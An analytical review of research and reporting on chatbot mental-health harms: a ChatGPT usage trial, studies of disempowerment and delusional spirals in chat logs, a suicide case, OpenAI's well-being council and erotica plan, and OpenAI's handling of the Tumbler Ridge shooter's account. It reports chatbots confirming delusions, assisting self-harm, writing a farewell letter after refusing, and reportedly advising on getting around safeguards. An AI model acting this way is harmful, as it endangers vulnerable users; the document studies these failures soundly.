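*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the experiment. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 people completed the study. Each participant received one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice), both assigned at random. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with family and friends,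 emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive or otherwise problematic use.

The table gives the main results for loneliness and dependence, in points on each scale. The comparisons between versions and topics adjust for how long people used ChatGPT.

| Comparison | Loneliness (1 to 4) | Dependence (1 to 5) | Assigned at random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | 0.04 lower | 0.07 lower | Yes |
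| Engaging voice instead of text | 0.03 lower | 0.11 lower | Yes |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | 0.03 higher | 0.06 lower | Yes |
| More time per day | Higher | Higher | No |

The effects of voice were small and faded among people who used ChatGPT for longer, but they ran in the opposite direction from what the usage data had suggested. In ordinary use, most signs of emotional involvement appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text, which makes voice look riskier. When the researchers randomly assigned people a version, they found no clear evidence that voice made users more emotional. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional contact probably choose voice. Random assignment was needed to separate the effect of voice from the kind of person who chooses it.

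Adjusting for time weakens this advantage a little, because the version people used affected how long they talked. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people using text. Comparing people with equal usage across versions therefore means comparing somewhat different kinds of people.

The more worrying result, that heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent and less social, has the same weakness as the usage data, because participants chose how long to talk. ChatGPT may have made heavy users lonelier, or people who were having a bad month may have talked to it more. The correlation between total use and the change in time spent with others was −0.22, so use accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that change.

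On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues can't attribute either change to ChatGPT, because they had no comparison group without a chatbot and the season may have contributed. About six in ten of the 2,539 people they recruited did not complete the study. If people left because the conversations upset them, the results look better than they should.

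Researchers can also learn very little about people in danger from a trial of this size. At the weekly rate OpenAI later estimated, a random group of 981 users would include one or two with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The weekly questionnaires resembled progress feedback in psychotherapy, but they were for research, and no therapist was following the people who filled them in.

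### Disempowerment in separate conversations

Studying rare cases requires a much larger sample. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

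Suppose a man tells Claude that his brother is turning the family against him. Claude might agree, declare that the brother doesn't deserve forgiveness, and write a message breaking off contact, which the man sends. Whether this disempowered him depends on what the brother was doing and what the man thinks about forgiveness, and the transcript may show neither. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to such harm. They also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user saying he regretted sending a message.

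| Kind of distortion | What happens in the conversation | Severe potential | Signs that harm had occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | The user leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action | The user leaves personal decisions or actions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

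Signs of harmful action are slightly more common than severe potential for it because the last column also covers conversations with only moderate potential. In the whole sample, about 720 conversations contained signs that someone had adopted a false belief, and about 270 contained signs that someone had acted against their own values. These are probably underestimates, because a man who regrets the message to his brother is counted only if he returns to the same conversation and says so.

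The severity ratings are also less precise than they look. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every case except the severe ones.

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that the person had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't theirs, but people who appeared to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations favourably.

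This adds to the evidence from the faulty GPT-4o update that approval is a poor guide to harm. A user who regrets a message can give the conversation a low rating, but one who now believes that the police are following him, and thinks Claude helped him see it, will probably thank Claude. The users who most need help are then the least likely to complain. The ratings are also limited because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

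Anthropic doesn't train Claude on raw approval alone. Sharma and colleagues tested one of its preference models, which score possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed how common disempowering answers were. Users seem to like such answers, and although the preference model did not favour them, it did not reliably prevent them either.

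Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss painful subjects, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Separate conversations can't show which of these happened. Anthropic calls its data "snapshots" in its summary of the study and says its safeguards may miss patterns that develop over time because they work mainly on individual exchanges.

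### Complete histories of 19 people

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026), a team led from Stanford University collected the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. One person exchanged more than 121,000 messages with a chatbot in 583 days, about 208 a day. The researchers read samples, listed 28 behaviours, and used a language model to check every message for them.

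A long conversation history shows how a person's use of a chatbot developed. One participant used the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. A reviewer who saw only an early conversation would have seen someone writing a story. Another participant asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted the message into one new conversation after another. A reviewer might take any one of these conversations for odd roleplay, but together they show that the participant was trying to keep a relationship with the chatbot going.

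The histories also show that a person in danger may seldom mention it. Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and one of the 19 people in the study died by suicide. Even if each message came from a different conversation, a reviewer who drew one of the 4,761 conversations at random would have had only a 1.4% chance of seeing one. The real number may be higher, because the researchers set a strict threshold and people sometimes use euphemisms. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of these messages, and encouraged or assisted it after about 10%.

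With messages in order, researchers can also ask who influences whom. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a statistical model to nearly the same set of logs. In their model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with every turn:

influence after t turns = starting strength × 2^(−t/h),

where h is the half-life, the number of turns in which the influence halves. The last column of the table is calculated with this formula.

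| Influence | Starting strength | Half-life in turns | Left after three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.55 |

Users had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot that faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages lasted longest, and over whole conversations it was the largest of the four effects. If this is right, a chatbot that has once agreed with a delusion tends to keep bringing it up after the user's remark has stopped having an effect. A reviewer who judged each reply only against the message before it would miss most of this effect.

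The model shows which messages tend to follow others, but it can't establish causation. A man might hint at a belief, see the chatbot put it into words, and then state it himself. The chatbot's message predicts his, but he may have held the belief all along. An experiment that exposed people to delusional replies would settle the question, but Mehta and colleagues rightly rule it out as unethical. The labels are also uncertain, because when the language model marked a user's message as delusional, human raters disagreed about a third of the time.

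### How far 19 people can stand for others

Participants in the Stanford research had to recognise that they had been harmed, or have relatives who did, and then be willing to share their logs. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation that had documented almost 300 such cases by early 2026, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). Someone who still believes in his discovery has no reason to volunteer. Moore and colleagues also excluded logs that showed no delusions, which is why all 19 participants had them. Two of the 19 account for 48% of the messages, so averages over all messages depend heavily on a few participants.

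A group chosen in this way can't show how common such harm is. It also can't show which behaviours are warning signs, because it includes no heavy users who came to no harm. All 19 people treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. Even if every seriously harmed user does so, flagging this behaviour would again produce far more false alarms than correct ones. If 1 user in 10,000 is harmed and 5% of the others treat the chatbot as sentient, only about 1 alarm in 500 would be correct.

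The logs are better evidence of what can happen and how. They show that a chatbot can agree with a delusion for months, which a sample of short conversations could not have established. They can also be used to build realistic tests. *DelusionEval* (2026) turned the transcripts of 18 such users into 677 conversation histories, gave them to newer models, and found that the models still showed behaviours associated with delusional spirals. Such a test is useful even if the 18 users were not typical.

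### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. She had been living with her parents, who had helped her find a therapist and doctors. None of them knew how serious her condition was, and neither did her closest friend. Months later the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT. Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared them with the American broadcaster NPR, whose account appears in Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

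Most of the record is ordinary. Rottenberg asked for recipes, worked on job applications and looked for a name for her puppy. She also used a prompt she had found online to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry, and told it she was having suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT praised her courage, advised her to seek professional support and make a safety plan, and gave her the number of the American crisis line, 988. It refused twice to write a farewell letter for her, then wrote one the third time.

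A reviewer who drew one of her conversations at random would probably have seen a recipe or a covering letter. A reviewer who saw her disclosure would have found a reply with several features that developers look for, including the crisis line and advice to talk to a therapist. Either of the two refusals would have looked like a working safeguard.

The advice to find a therapist missed the problem, because Rottenberg already had one and was not telling the therapist about her suicidal thoughts. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, read the record for NPR. She thought ChatGPT had responded to what Rottenberg asked rather than to her state of mind. Whiteside thought it should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist or anyone else, and helped her find a way to tell them. She also noticed a sense of shame that ChatGPT never addressed.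 Whiteside could see this because she had the whole history, and she also knew how it had ended.

A reviewer could not have learned from the record alone that Rottenberg had died. A user who stops writing may have died, recovered or switched to another chatbot, and all three look the same in usage data.

Case supervision might not have saved her either, because her therapist didn't know she was suicidal and so could not have raised it. She had confided in ChatGPT instead of the people who could have acted on the warning. Reiley believes that without ChatGPT to confide in, her daughter would have been more open with them and might still be alive. This is possible, but a record of what she told ChatGPT can't show what she would have told someone else.

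The disempowerment study used Clio to describe groups of conversations with severe signs of vulnerability. One group included people who felt unable to tell those treating them how bad things were. Anthropic could use that finding to train Claude to ask users whether they are holding back in this way, but could not use it to alert any individual's therapist.

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that can alert someone outside the conversation. A user names a person, who has to agree. If ChatGPT detects a serious risk of self-harm, a small trained team reviews the situation and may send that person a short message suggesting that they check in. The message includes nothing from the conversation. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, called the feature a small step in the right direction and pointed out that a user can avoid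 it by opening another account. The feature also depends on the user naming someone in advance, which is hard for a person who is ashamed of being unwell. OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been good but gave no figures.

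## OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that Trusted Contact was coming and said two groups of outside experts had helped develop it. One was the Global Physician Network, whose clinicians also write and rate replies for ChatGPT. The other was the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a small group of researchers who advise the company on how its products affect people's mental health.

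OpenAI introduced the council on 14 October 2025. A few hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The council's members reportedly all objected to the plan in January 2026. OpenAI continued with it, then put it on hold in March after employees and investors had also objected.

### Members and terms

OpenAI first described the council on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), which said the company had begun convening the group earlier that year. The October announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), makes the council's start sound less formal. It says staff had been consulting many of the experts individually before the company widened its search to psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use and respond to computers. The council held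 its first session in person the week before the announcement.

Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names all eight initial members.

| Member | Affiliation in October 2025 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| David Bickham | Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard | Social media and young people's mental health |
| Mathilde Cerioli | everyone.AI, a nonprofit | AI and children's development |
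| Munmun De Choudhury | Georgia Tech | Online technology and mental health |
| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Hunter College and Arcade Therapeutics | Digital games for mental health |
| Sara Johansen | Stanford | Digital mental health |
| David Mohr | Northwestern | Technology for preventing and treating depression and anxiety |
| Andrew Przybylski | Oxford | Effects of video games and social media on well-being |
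| Robert Ross | Formerly head of The California Endowment, a health foundation | Public health and paediatrics |

OpenAI chose the members itself. For example, Georgia Tech's *Professor to Advise OpenAI on Improving Well-Being Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company invited De Choudhury because of her work on young people's mental health.

The council meets regularly with OpenAI's staff to discuss matters such as how a model should behave in sensitive situations. It also helps the company define and measure well-being, which could be its most influential work because developers train models towards what they measure. If the council persuaded OpenAI to measure whether users still see their friends, as well as whether they liked a reply, the change could affect every later model.

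The members have no power to make decisions. OpenAI wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". *OpenAI establishes eight-member wellness council to guide healthy AI interactions* (Gülen, 2025) reported that the council would monitor AI safety and users' well-being, but OpenAI's terms give it no monitoring role and don't mention access to the conversations it would need to monitor. The members depend on what the company's staff tell them, much as a supervisor depends on what a counsellor brings to the session.

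### Parental controls and alerts to parents

The clearest documented influence of the council's members is on ChatGPT's parental controls, released in September 2025. Parents can link their account to that of a child aged 13 or over, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detects that the child is in acute distress. OpenAI says it asked individual members which controls to build first and how to notify parents. It also says their advice shaped the tone of the alerts, which are meant to sound caring and respectful to both the teenager and the family.

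The tone of such a message can affect how a parent responds. Suppose a girl of 15 tells ChatGPT late at night that she doesn't want to wake up tomorrow. If her father reads only "Self-harm content detected on linked account", he may storm into her room and take her phone away. If he instead reads that she may be having a hard time, along with suggestions for starting a conversation, he is more likely to sit down and ask her about it. A psychologist who has worked with families can improve the message for every parent who receives it.

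She can't tell whether this particular father should receive the alert. If the girl is afraid of him, even a well-worded one could make her night worse.

Only OpenAI has described this influence, and it has not published the alerts as they were before the members commented, so outsiders can't judge how much the advice changed them. The controls also came out before the council formally existed, so the credit belongs to individual advisers, who helped the company carry out a decision it had already made.

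### The missing suicide prevention specialist

Soon after the announcement, the technology site Ars Technica criticised OpenAI for leaving suicide prevention specialists off the council, according to ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT*. The same article reports that the first meeting dealt mainly with how AI could improve well-being, such as by helping people feel more connected to others.

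The omission stood out because suicide was the most serious harm that people had accused ChatGPT of contributing to. By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. In one, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in April 2025, alleges that the chatbot repeatedly discussed methods of suicide with him.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the criticism publicly. It could have replied that Mohr studies depression and that its Global Physician Network includes people who work in crisis intervention. This would only partly answer the criticism, because clinicians in the network help decide how ChatGPT should reply to someone in crisis, while the council advises on matters such as which safeguards to build first. A specialist on the council would be useful in setting those priorities, and might also know from experience how parents react to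 an alert.

The council did not overlook suicide, however. One of its members gave the bluntest warning about it in the dispute over erotica.

### The plan for sexually explicit chats

Altman announced the plan on X, saying that OpenAI wanted to "treat adult users like adults". Most of what is publicly known about the council's objection comes from the *Wall Street Journal*'s later reporting on events inside the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* says the *Journal* found that Altman had not told employees in advance, and that some were frustrated because the company had introduced its well-being advisers only hours earlier. Altman had also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue.

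OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. It would have allowed sexual text but not sexual images, audio or video.

In January, OpenAI briefed the council on its progress. Members warned that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member mentioned users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council it intended to go ahead despite members' concerns. If so, members had little chance of changing the plan at the briefing.

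Accounts differ on whether the council voted. The Decoder's opening summary reports that the members voted unanimously against the feature, but the article itself describes them pushing back at the briefing. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which relies on the same *Journal* report, describes a unanimous warning from a group of eight. OpenAI's terms for the council do not provide for votes. Most likely all the members objected without holding a formal vote, which would have had no more force than their objections.

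The evidence for the warning about dependence was thin. The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues could not show that heavy use causes dependence, and was not designed to test sexual conversations. A psychologist could still reasonably expect sexual intimacy to strengthen an attachment. The members were judging before the evidence existed, as supervisors often have to.

The warning about minors had firmer support. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour instead of checking identity documents. According to the *Journal*, OpenAI's system at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week, that would mean 12 million misclassified. Even if only one in twenty of them had asked for erotica, the feature would have reached 600,000 minors without any of them having to trick the age check.

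OpenAI told the *Journal* that its age prediction met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. Both may be true, but an error rate that is acceptable for break reminders may be far too high for erotica. OpenAI could have made the system stricter by treating doubtful cases as minors. But with about 800 million adults using ChatGPT each week, every extra 1% wrongly classed as minors would force another 8 million adults to prove their age or go without the feature.

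### Why OpenAI put the plan on hold

In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users. It still intended to release the feature, and a spokesperson told the *Journal* it would produce smut, not pornography. On 25 March, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely.

By then the feature had several other problems, which The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) sets out from the *Financial Times* report:

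- Engineers struggled to train models to write erotica after earlier training had taught them to avoid it. When the training data included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out.
- Some employees doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity.
- Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".
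- Age prediction had an error rate of about 10%. The Next Web describes this as the share of users it misclassified, which is not the same measure as the *Journal*'s 12% of minors.

heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* summarises the same report as saying that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive. On that reading, the council's advice played at most a supporting part.

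OpenAI's own explanation is more consistent with the council having influenced the decision. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that the company confirmed the hold to the *Financial Times* and said it wanted long-term research into sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the product. This reason is very close to the first objection that council members had raised in January. But employees had raised similar concerns about compulsive use and people withdrawing from real relationships, so the resemblance doesn't show whose argument persuaded the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* adds that there had been talk inside OpenAI of dropping the project.

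Because OpenAI had so many reasons to stop, the hold is very little evidence of the council's influence. Suppose the other problems alone had an 80% chance of stopping the feature, and that taking the council's advice seriously would have raised this to 90%. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that OpenAI took the advice seriously, and a 50% chance that it ignored it, should raise the first figure only to 53% after learning of the hold. A case in which only the council objected would be far more informative, as would an internal record of why OpenAI changed its mind.

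OpenAI's conduct in January is better evidence. Despite its advisers' unanimous opposition, it kept working towards a launch for about two more months, which it would not have done if it had treated their opposition as a veto.

The objection may also have had an effect by becoming public. After the *Journal* printed the phrase "sexy suicide coach", any investor worried about OpenAI's reputation could see how the feature would look if something went wrong, and the hold followed that same month. This explanation is plausible, though no report confirms it. If it is correct, the advice had more influence after the newspaper published it than it had in the meeting.

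Council members advised OpenAI on how to carry out parental controls it had already decided to introduce, and OpenAI says it listened. They also told the company not to go ahead with its erotica plan, which its chief executive had announced and expected to make money from. Two cases are too few to prove a pattern, but most companies would find it easier to accept advice on carrying out a decision than advice to abandon one.

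### Would a veto have been better?

A veto would have stopped the feature in January, before engineers spent more time on it. It would also have given the decision to people who, unlike Altman, were not responsible for the company's growth. Without one, the council's members could only repeat the warning, resign or speak out.

But the case for erotica rested partly on adults' freedom to choose what they read. OpenAI had not chosen the council's eight specialists in mental health, technology and child development to weigh that freedom against the risks, and nobody had elected them. A company that chooses its own advisers can pick people likely to agree with it, and would have more reason to do so if those advisers could block its products.

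A milder remedy would be for OpenAI to promise that, before launching anything most of the council opposes, it will publish the objection and its reply. The company would still make the decision, as it wants to, but in January it would have had to explain why a system that misjudged so many minors was good enough. Staff might then tell the council less, or tell it later, so the promise would work only if OpenAI also had to consult the council before announcing certain kinds of features.

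### Departures and later work

By June 2026, OpenAI's page about the council listed six members and no longer included Johansen and Przybylski. The page gave no reason for the change, kept its original date and still referred to the six as "this initial group".

Johansen probably left because she took a job at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), published on 6 August, lists her as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. The date of her move is not public. Przybylski's Oxford profile, Oxford Internet Institute's *Programme on Adolescent Well-Being in the Digital Age*, still listed him as a member in January 2026, the month of the briefing on erotica. Neither he nor OpenAI seems to have publicly explained why he left, and the timing alone is not evidence that he left over the dispute.

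As an employee, Johansen presumably sees more of the company's plans and helps make policy directly, so she may be able to do more for users than she could as an adviser. But she can no longer judge OpenAI from outside. If advisers come to see the council as a route to a job at OpenAI, they may become more careful about what they tell the company.

The council's known work since the dispute is limited. OpenAI credited it with helping on Trusted Contact in February, but did not mention the council in August when describing its work with the American Psychological Association. The two organisations plan to produce guidance for parents, help clinicians and school psychologists recognise overreliance on AI, and bring together teenagers, families and clinicians to discuss what young people need. OpenAI didn't describe any role for the association in approving ChatGPT's behaviour. As a national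 professional body, the association has a standing that individual advisers lack, because it can issue its own guidance that contradicts OpenAI's.

### Powers compared with other outside groups

In April 2026, Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* announced a similar council, the AI Wellbeing Expert Council, which advises on teenagers' use of the company's AI. Some of its members already sat on Meta's panels on suicide and self-harm, youth and body image. Newer members specialise in responsible AI, and their affiliations include the National Council for Suicide Prevention. Meta's council therefore has the expertise that critics found missing from OpenAI's.

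The council's first known work also concerned parents. Its members advised on a feature that now lets parents who supervise a teenager's account see which topics the teenager has raised with Meta AI in the past seven days, including topics on which the AI refused to answer. Parents see a category such as "mental health" but not the conversation. If a mother sees that category three weeks in a row, her son might be writing an essay about anxiety or he might be unwell, but she can ask him. Meta gave no details of what the council's members changed.

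OpenAI has set much more detailed terms for another group of outsiders. In November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organisations would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

| | OpenAI's well-being council | Meta's well-being council | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Individuals invited by OpenAI | Members of three Meta panels, plus new experts | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
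| Access | Meetings and briefings; no access to conversations mentioned | Meetings and updates; no access to conversations mentioned | Work on site in a secure environment |
| Publication | No terms given | No terms given | Written rules, with periods for disclosure |
| Disagreements | OpenAI decides | No procedure given | Procedure for oversight and disputes |
| Conflicts of interest | No terms given | No terms given | Disclosure and cool-off periods |

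The assessors' terms show that OpenAI can give outsiders written rules. Similar rules would have helped the council in 2026. A publication rule could have covered the January objection. A cool-off period, which usually delays a move between assessing a company and working for it, could have covered Johansen's new job. OpenAI may have thought such rules unnecessary for people who advise but don't issue findings.

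Neither company says whether it pays its council. Przybylski's profile mentions his work for OpenAI and a similar advisory role at Google, then says that he "donates any profits to charity". This suggests that such work can be paid, but it doesn't show that this council's work was. Readers should be able to take any payment into account, though it wouldn't make the advice worthless, since clinical supervisors are often paid too.

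Meta doesn't mention a veto for its new council. It described an earlier council, which advises on virtual and augmented reality, as "non-decisional", in contrast to its Oversight Board. The board is an outside body that reviews individual decisions to remove posts or leave them up, and Meta has agreed to follow its rulings. This arrangement would be harder to copy for a chatbot, because Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, but a user has already read a chatbot's bad reply by the time anyone reviews it.

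## Human review of one user's conversations before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police about one user's ChatGPT conversations. The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Unlike people who carry out aggregate reviews, the employees were looking at a particular person's conversations while there was still time to act on them. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account but did not contact the police.

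On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

### The decision in June 2025

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) gives the fullest account of how OpenAI decided whether to alert the police. Over several days, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged her posts, and they alarmed the employees who read them. Some thought she might commit real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the police, but the leaders decided against it.

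Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting. The reviewers found that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, but when considering whether to refer her to the police, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". A spokeswoman described the threshold to the *Journal* slightly differently, as a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The difference could matter because someone can be dangerous without having described a plan.

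Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return did not detect her, and the company found the account only after her name became public.

OpenAI told the *Journal* that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause them and their families. These concerns are serious because people also write about shootings when they are working on a novel or frightened by the news, and most flags for a danger this rare will be false alarms.

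The police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. An officer who knew about the guns might have taken the conversations more seriously than OpenAI's staff did. But the police had intervened before, and the shooting still happened. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the British Columbia government asserts that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible, but nobody can know what the police would have done, or whether their response would still have made a difference eight months later.

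A test of imminent harm also works poorly when staff decide only once. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of attacking someone in the next year, spread evenly over the year. The chance for the coming week is about 0.02%, so a reviewer who asks only whether harm is imminent will conclude that it isn't. A 1% risk may not justify calling the police, but it is a good reason to look again next week, as a supervisor would. After OpenAI banned the user, it could review further conversations only if it recognised her new account.

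### Changes to the threshold

By the time O'Leary wrote her letter, OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Reviewers could now find an imminent risk even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, the company would have told the police about the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds in the automated system. Sam Altman later apologised to the town for the company's failure to alert the police.

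OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still says that the company notifies the police of an "imminent and credible risk". OpenAI therefore seems to have changed its threshold for notifying the police less than it has changed the evidence its reviewers need.

O'Leary said only that the work with experts had begun "several months ago". Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had changed the criteria but got no answer. If the change came in the autumn of 2025, the new criteria may have been in force while Van Rootselaar was using her second account. They would still have helped only if the system had flagged that account or someone had gone back to the old case, and O'Leary doesn't mention any review of earlier decisions. A supervisor who realises she has been underestimating a kind of risk will think of current clients who may be in danger, whereas OpenAI's new criteria,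 like a retrained model, applied to later cases.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February, so that is about one referral for every 4.5 million users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

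To show whether its threshold for referral is in the right place, OpenAI would have to report two figures besides the number of referrals: how often the police found a real danger, and how many people its staff reviewed, decided not to refer, and later learned had hurt someone. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing either figure. Soon after the shooting, the law professor Michael Geist argued for greater openness instead of more reports to the police (Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). Even someone who wants more reports would need both figures to know whether the reports were doing any good.

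### Allegations in the lawsuits

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 more complaints, filed on 2 September by people who had been at the school during the shooting. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigations team judged Van Rootselaar a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the police. They also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation, and that Altman ratified the decision.

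OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision or that the investigators reported to him. They report to Kwon, who also denied that political or public relations concerns influenced the decision.

In the statements Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't say whether the investigators recommended a referral. In the *Journal*'s account, employees disagreed and leaders settled the matter, which is an ordinary part of management. But if the investigators had agreed to recommend a referral, the leaders overruled the people whose job was to assess threats.

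No court has decided whether the allegations are true. OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

### What the reviewers had to judge

If a counsellor told her supervisor that a client had spent several days describing shootings, the supervisor would ask what the client meant to do. The supervisor would also ask how the counsellor had replied, because supervision covers the counsellor's work too.

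OpenAI gives its reviewers a narrower job. According to its April account, they read the flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They then decide whether the user has broken the rules or may commit violence, and whether to escalate or dismiss the case. They can presumably see ChatGPT's replies, but the job described in the account doesn't include judging whether those replies helped or made things worse. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* describes the reviewers as trained in OpenAI's usage policies, which are rules for users. Other employees may have examined the replies to Van Rootselaar, but neither O'Leary nor the *Journal* mentions this.

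ChatGPT's replies may have been part of the problem. *Mother Jones*, an American magazine, reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made and advised her on getting around its safeguards. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered that her conversations be released on 8 December, with narrow redactions. The judge called ChatGPT's responses to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems "a central issue" (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

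If the conversations flagged in June 2025 included replies like these, they were a reason to look for the same fault in ChatGPT's conversations with other people, because banning one user does not correct the model.

Outsiders have also had trouble seeing the replies. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). The company is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

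Rijo describes a similar problem in Brazil, where police arrested a farmer after OpenAI passed on information about him. They accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The farmer's lawyer denies that his client is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators could not tell whether ChatGPT had encouraged him or tried to talk him out of it.

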